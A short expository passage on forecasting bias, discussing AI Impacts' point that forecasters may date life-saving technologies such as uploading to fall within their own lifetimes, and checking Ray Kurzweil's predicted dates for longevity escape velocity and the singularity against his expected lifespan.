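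AI Impacts points out that the bias could still affect predictions of events that might save the forecaster's life, such as uploading. Nobody has tested this on a large set of predictions. Kurzweil's dates give mixed support. He was born in 1948, and his date of 2032 for escape velocity fits the pattern well because an average American man of his age can expect to live until about 2035. His first date for it, 2011, didn't fit, because he would have been only 63. The date he has kept for the singularity, 2045, doesn't fit either, because he would be 97.
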